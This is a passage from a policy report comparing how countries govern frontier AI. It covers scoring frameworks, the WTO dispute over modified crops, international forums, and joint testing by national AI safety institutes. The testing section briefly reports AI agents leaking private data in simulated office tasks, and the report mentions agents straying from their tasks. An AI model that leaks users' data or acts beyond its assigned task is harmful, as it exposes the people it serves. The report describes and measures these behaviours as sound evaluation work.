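3. Comprehensiveness and scope
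4. User rights, protection and agency
5. Socioeconomic impact and innovation

The evaluator scores several sub-criteria for each criterion from 1 to 5, with a citation to the relevant provision. A 1 means that a search found nothing, a 3 that a concrete provision exists but lacks important details, and a 5 that the provision is fully specified. If the documents don't contain enough information to choose a score, the evaluator marks the item "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1. This matters for countries like China, where official information on enforcement is incomplete.

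With the default weights, the total is the average of the five category scores. Enforceability is one of six criteria in its category, so it makes up a thirtieth of the total. A country with a 1 for AI risk governance and a 5 for everything else would get 4.2, the same as a country with a 5 for risk governance and a 4 for everything else. Prabhakar and colleagues anticipated this problem and advise readers to start with the category results. They also concede that the steps between scores may not be equal, which makes any average questionable.

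The framework does not yet rank the eight jurisdictions. Prabhakar and colleagues find that the EU and South Korea rely on comprehensive statutes, the United States on executive action and existing agencies, Britain on sectoral regulators, Japan and Singapore on guidance, and China on linked rules for platforms, content and data. They give example scores for only one sub-criterion, legal force, with a 5 for the EU and South Korea and a 2 for Singapore. Independent evaluators have not applied the full method, so nobody knows whether two evaluators would score the same country alike.

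The EU and South Korea both score 5 for legal force because their laws are binding statutes, but these matching scores are of limited use to a developer. The Toronto company would risk a fine of up to $30 million, or 3 per cent of its turnover, in the EU and about $20,000 in South Korea. Sub-criteria on sanctions might separate the two, but they would make up only a small part of the total score.

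The method would also miss most of the American rules. By default, a national portfolio excludes subnational law, and the only US statutes that bind frontier developers are state laws. A default American portfolio would therefore contain none of the Toronto company's duties in California and New York. Prabhakar and colleagues let evaluators use a different scope if they declare it in advance, which would be better for frontier AI.

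They acknowledge that the method favours what governments write down. It can underrate guidance that companies follow closely, or a public body that works well without detailed rules, as the AI Security Institute arguably does. It can also overrate a carefully written law that nobody enforces. Wiener and colleagues' comparison of 100 risks had the same weakness.

Any table of legal duties has the same limits. A reader could not have learned from the text of Japan's Act that some companies were not cooperating with the government's inquiries.

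## International coordination: where national styles cause friction

The Toronto company would have to prove similar things in several ways, but none of the governments involved would need to object to how the others decide. National styles cause friction between countries when one government's way of judging a risk blocks something another government wants, as happened with genetically modified crops. The United States won its case over the crops at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2006, but its trade office still lists the case as pending.

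### The crops Europe was slow to approve

In the late 1990s the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops without announcing it. Several member states also banned varieties that the EU had already approved. In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. American officials estimated the lost maize exports at about $300 million a year.

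A WTO treaty on food safety and on animal and plant health requires governments that restrict imports on these grounds to justify the restrictions with scientific evidence and a risk assessment. The treaty turned a difference in national style into a legal question about whose risk assessment was good enough. The United States held that risk assessment is objective expert work, and that public values come in afterwards, when officials decide what to do about the risk.

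Jasanoff and four other scholars disputed this in an unsolicited submission, usually called the academics' brief. The submission, *Amicus Curiae Brief* (Busch, Grove-White and colleagues, 2004), sorted risks by how much is known and by how far people agree on the methods and on the values to protect. Certainty and consensus had both been high in earlier disputes over salmon and asbestos, so an ordinary risk assessment could settle them. Both were low for modified crops because the technology was new, its effects depended on how farmers in different places used it, and people disagreed about what counted as harm.

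The scholars concluded from this that the WTO should not impose any single form of risk assessment. They argued that Europe's delay was not "undue" because it was using the time to run field trials and consult the public. They also wanted the WTO panel to act like a court reviewing a government agency, checking that the government had deliberated properly but leaving the substance of the decision alone.

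The panel reported in September 2006. It found that Europe had maintained a moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, though Europe had denied having one, according to the case summary in the US Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel also found that Europe had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products in the complaint, and that all the national bans at issue broke the treaty because they did not rest on proper risk assessments. Nothing in the record showed that the evidence was insufficient for a risk assessment, according to a summary of the ruling by the environmental law database InforMEA. The panel accepted the academics' brief but said it had not needed to take it into account. Jasanoff later wrote that the scholars had not expected to win and had meant the brief as an experiment.

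The panel condemned the moratorium only for causing delay and did not decide whether modified crops were safe. This was close to the review of procedure that the scholars had asked for, except that the panel found the procedure too slow.

The victory changed little. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate with trade sanctions, and a month later the two sides agreed to suspend the arbitration. Canada and Argentina settled in 2009 and 2010. According to the WTO's *EC — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2010), the EU said at a WTO meeting in December 2010 that it had authorised 34 modified products since the panel began, and the United States replied that it had authorised none since August. In 2015 the EU let each member state ban growing modified crops for reasons other than safety, such as land use, and more than half of them did.

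The European Commission worked to approve imports of the crops that mattered most to American and Canadian exporters, but pushed less hard for planting them in Europe, where opposition was strongest. Pollack and Shaffer write in *When Cooperation Fails* that law and politics on both sides stayed "strikingly resistant to change", and that each side took the argument to whichever international forum suited it.

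### Protecting how a country reasons

Subsidiarity is the principle that the lowest level of government able to make a decision should make it. Jasanoff extends this to knowledge with her principle of epistemic subsidiarity, under which international regimes should protect a country's legitimate ways of reasoning about risk, much as they should protect its voting system. The principle covers how a country decides as well as what it decides. Jasanoff describes three ways to apply it and finds a weakness in each.

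Under coexistence, each country keeps its own system and promises only that its choices will not undermine anyone else's. The EU's rules for growing genetically modified and ordinary crops side by side work like this. The weakness is that effects can cross boundaries. Honey bees fly between the two kinds of field, so organic beekeepers cannot guarantee that their bees have avoided modified pollen.

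Countries can each keep their own rules about what chatbots say. China, for example, can test a chatbot's answers about Chinese history without affecting people in other countries. Separate national rules work badly for dangerous AI abilities, because models that anyone can download and agents that stray from their tasks can cross borders.

Jasanoff's second arrangement, cosmopolitanism, asks countries to accept each other's decisions and try to understand the reasons for them. In regulation, this in practice means mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test, audit or approval. She sees unequal power as the obstacle to this arrangement. Her example is the 1984 gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. A New York judge sent the victims' case back to India. Indian lawyers then developed new doctrines of corporate liability,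 but these had no influence in the United States, although American chemical technology had moved easily to India. Mutual recognition for frontier AI could be just as one-sided, since most of the developers and much of the evidence are American.

Mutual recognition can be slow. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but did not do so until 2017, after each had spent years observing the other's inspectors at work.

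Constitutionalism, the third arrangement, governs national differences through shared principles about what countries owe each other. Jasanoff considers it the most demanding, because countries would first have to spell out assumptions about science that they have never written down. These include why each country trusts the experts it does, which few officials in Washington or Berlin could explain.

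### What governments have set up

Governments have created a crowded set of international channels for AI since 2023.

| Channel | What it has produced | Who stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes, since 2024 | Joint tests and a guide to good testing | China |
| G7 Hiroshima Process, since 2023 | Principles, a code of conduct and developers' answers to a common questionnaire | China, and any developer that prefers not to answer |
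| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Reviews of the scientific evidence, without policy advice | The United States withheld its backing from the 2026 edition |
| ISO and IEC standards | A standard for how organisations manage AI, and others on terms and methods | Few campaign groups can afford to take part |
| Council of Europe convention, since 2024 | A treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | China and South Korea, which did not negotiate it |
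| Summits, since 2023 | Declarations and voluntary company promises | The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris |

The AI summits have included the most countries but produced the weakest results. At Bletchley in 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, but did not agree on what anyone had to do about it. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. Vice President Vance criticized excessive regulation, while Britain said the text was too vague on global governance and national security. Both countries and China signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but it contained no binding duties.

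The Hiroshima Process was supposed to help national rules fit together. Its code of conduct has eleven items, which include testing models before release, monitoring them afterwards and sharing information about incidents. By May 2024, 49 countries and regions had joined a group that supports it. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* expected the code to affect national practice through companies, which could use it as common guidance, for instance in contracts, and through governments, which could build it into their own laws. About twenty organisations, several of them large Japanese companies, answered the first questionnaire on the code in 2025. But no G7 government has made the code itself binding, and the EU had independent experts write a separate one.

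Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the International AI Safety Report, and about thirty governments nominated people to advise on it. The report is the closest AI has to the shared science that people in the 1970s expected would make countries' chemical rules alike. As with chemicals, governments still have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough to act on.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, has written the only treaty on AI. In Jasanoff's terms, the treaty is constitutional, because it sets common principles and leaves the means to each country. Governments that join have a lot of freedom. They can apply the treaty's duties to private companies or deal with those companies through other measures, and they need not apply the treaty to national security.

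International standards have a similar limit. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes the procedures an organisation should use to manage its AI, so a developer could be certified under it and still release a model that can break into a hospital's network.

China takes part in the summits and the standards committees, but not in the network of institutes. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. Governments are creating forums where they expect their own view to do well, as they did with genetically modified crops.

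### Whose tests count

If national styles cause friction, it should show in arguments over whose tests count and how much testers must disclose. The best place to look is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, because its members test the same models together. The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name.

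Before the network's first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same public tests. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent, against final scores of 94.8 in Britain and 96.4 in the United States. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the difference to how each team's software read the answers and how long an answer it allowed. After the teams shared and corrected their code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

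American and British teams deliberately gave a model different instructions on a reading test to find out how much the instructions mattered. The American team spent time writing instructions that helped the model do well and let it reason step by step, while the British team gave it basic instructions. The American score was more than nine points higher. Because the teams planned the difference in instructions, the gap need not reflect different national habits.

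Singapore and South Korea later found a much larger gap. Each country's institute built its own simulated workplace, gave AI agents ordinary office work such as onboarding new staff or handling refunds, and checked whether the agents did it correctly without leaking private data. The best model did everything correctly and safely in 40 per cent of Singapore's runs but only 8 per cent of South Korea's. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) attributes the gap to differences in the set-up and in the software that lets the model use tools.

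The two institutes then redesigned the exercise, wrote six tasks each and tested three models, not all of them the same as before. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report how often each model completed the tasks both correctly and safely:

| Tasks | Model | Singapore's laboratory | South Korea's laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
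| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Written by South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues stress how hard it was to reproduce each other's results, but their figures also support a more hopeful reading. Five of the six pairs are within five points, and the two laboratories ranked the three models in the same order for each set of tasks. They still disagreed about which model was best at simply completing the South Korean tasks, and the change of models may explain part of the improvement.

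On this evidence, governments could accept each other's rankings of models sooner than each other's scores. Rankings would help a company choose between products, but not a regulator whose law applies above a fixed score, because the same model could score above that threshold in one country and below it in another. The EU has the most at stake because its Code of Practice requires developers' evaluations to be reproducible.

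These discrepancies came from length limits, imitation email servers and the AI models that did the marking, and none looks like a clash of civic epistemologies. On a sample that people also checked, they disagreed with the marking model about safety in 18 per cent of cases in both countries. The Korea AI Safety Institute, however, had concluded from the earlier multilingual tests that grading is inherently subjective. The institutes also hire similar specialists who use similar tools, and South Korea built its test system on Inspect, the British software.

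The friction may be slight because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has avoided the contentious parts. In July 2026 it published its first joint guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on an American document. The guide covers how outside evaluators can define what they are measuring, choose a test and get a model to perform at its best. It does not cover how to interpret the results, how to test safeguards or, in any depth, how to test agents. Jasanoff's theory implies that countries would disagree over interpretation, because someone then has to say that a score is too high. Starting with the uncontroversial parts is sensible, and the members plan to turn to agents next. But five months after an American and a British institute might have agreed on a method, neither is closer to accepting the other's conclusions.

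Members have disagreed a little more over disclosure. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that in February 2026 they agreed evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but left open what evaluators should share. Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, withholding only details that would help an attacker or spoil a test, such as data on biological weapons. Singapore and South Korea hid the names of the models they tested, which the British institute does not always do. No member appears to have stopped cooperating over these differences.

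The members have also described the network differently. The British institute's account of the February agreement focused on trust and shared understanding. NIST, the American standards agency, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the United States takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The UK AI Security Institute's list of participants in the network's third joint exercise, on agents, does not include the United States.

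The sharpest disagreement over tests is between the United States and China, which do not test together. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives and treated frequent repetition as a fault. An answer on Chinese history or politics that helps a chatbot pass China's filing review can therefore count against it in the American evaluation, and sharing test code would not remove the conflict.

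### What governments threaten each other over

Most of the serious quarrels have been over trade, export controls and access to markets, as one would expect if economic interests drive conflict. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. In April the American mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models. In November South Korea promised, in a joint statement on trade, that its rules on online platforms and network fees would not discriminate against American companies. In December the United States threatened European service companies, including the AI developer Mistral, with fees and restrictions. It also paused a technology agreement with Britain after disagreements over Britain's digital services tax and other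 issues.

Most of this pressure was about platforms and taxes, not frontier AI, and its effect on AI law is hard to see. The Commission published the Code three months after the American letter, and South Korea kept both its compute threshold and its requirement that foreign companies appoint a local representative. But pressure can also discourage governments from proposing rules in the first place, and a government that has promised not to discriminate will think carefully before fining an American developer.

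Export controls have even less to do with how a country judges risk. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration also tried to control exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. In October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that they would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps.

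If the United States and China adopted identical safety tests, the chip controls and the Chinese list would stay, because each government wants to keep an advantage over the other. The argument over DeepSeek's answers would end only if the two countries also agreed about what a chatbot should say.

Both commercial interest and regulatory style shaped the dispute over modified crops. European caution had built up over years, and it became an international case because American farmers were losing sales. The United States based its argument on sound science because the WTO treaty on food safety and animal and plant health required scientific evidence. AI rules are unlikely to go through the same process. Busch and colleagues pointed out that this treaty is the only WTO agreement that requires rules to rest on science even when they treat everyone equally, and it does not apply to chatbots.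 The WTO's appeal court has also been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. A government that dislikes another's AI law is therefore more likely to threaten a tariff, which it can do without arguing about evidence.

Countries with opposed interests and regulatory styles can still reach agreements. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require either country to adopt the other's methods of proof, and neither had anything to gain from a machine starting a war.

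### Learning from the neighbours

National rules can also grow more alike because officials read each other's documents, and there is good evidence of this in East Asia. In 2017 Japan drafted principles for AI research specifically for discussion abroad, and they helped shape the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. A Japanese ministry's 2021 paper on AI governance took account of practice in the EU, the United States and Singapore. The next year, a white paper from a Chinese state research institute referred to Japan, the EU and the United States. Taiwan's guidelines for AI research cited Japanese and European principles, and in 2023 its government postponed a general AI law partly to align it with rules elsewhere.

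A law's contents are better evidence of foreign influence than a list of foreign documents in its preamble, which proves only that somebody consulted them. The contents show that officials adapt what they borrow. South Korea's Act and Japan's planned bill both attach domestically designed penalties to duties that resemble foreign ones. Countries seem to adopt foreign categories and thresholds easily, but their enforcement stays close to what their officials already know how to do.

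Commercial interest also encourages this learning. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China compete in the same supply chains, and a company that already follows a widely used standard can export more easily. A 2020 trade agreement among Singapore, Chile and New Zealand encourages its members to promote frameworks for the responsible use of AI. South Korea joined in 2024, and China has applied. The AI provisions commit members to little, but the agreement gives their regulators a reason to meet.

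### Common rules or protected differences

Harmonised rules would help most where a danger crosses borders. Careful testing in Britain does little good if another country lets a developer publish a more dangerous model for anyone to download. Countries without a laboratory would gain the most from common tests, since they can hardly check developers' claims themselves. A common rule would also address the British business secretary's fear of losing access to foreign models, because a developer would have no reason to withhold its models from Britain over a duty that applied everywhere.

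The case against a single international rule rests on limited knowledge and disagreement. Frontier AI today looks much like modified crops in 2004. Nobody can say how far to trust a reassuring test result, and governments disagree about whether the danger lies in the model, in its users or in falling behind. A single rule adopted now would spread any mistake to every country. If every country had set its training-compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, for example, a dangerous model trained with a fifth of that would escape the rules everywhere, whereas the EU's existing, lower threshold would catch it.

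People are also more likely to accept an unwelcome decision if officials reached it in a way they recognise. A harmonised test would have to start from some country's approach, and the network's first guide already builds on an American one. The Bhopal disaster suggests that this could harm countries with less power.

Protecting differences is difficult too, because Jasanoff's principle covers only "legitimate" ways of reasoning, and governments would disagree about which those are. Her main examples are democracies, where the public can at least punish a government that reasons in a way it dislikes. China's filing system might reflect what the Party wants more than what the Chinese public expects, and outsiders have no good way to find out. Democracies can abuse the principle too. In 2023 Germany, France and Italy argued for a lighter European approach to the largest models, which would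 have first benefited the companies they hoped to protect.

The two sides conflict less over incidents than over tests. A duty to warn the country affected would have spared Australia most of its 84-day wait in the Medicare case, without requiring agreement on who counts as an expert or how much risk is acceptable. Nuclear power offers a precedent. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to tell others about an accident whose radiation could reach them. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all signed it, though they regulated reactors very differently. Countries still mostly decided for themselves how safe their reactors had to be.

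The comparison is limited because governments ran or closely supervised the reactors and so were in a position to know about an accident, while for most AI agents a private company is the first to know. Under California's narrow definition of an incident, American officials might not have learned of the Medicare case in time to warn Canberra. An international duty would work only if each country first required its own developers to report such break-ins at home. The compact that Burnham wants to negotiate through the G20, which includes the United States and China, would cover rapid reporting.
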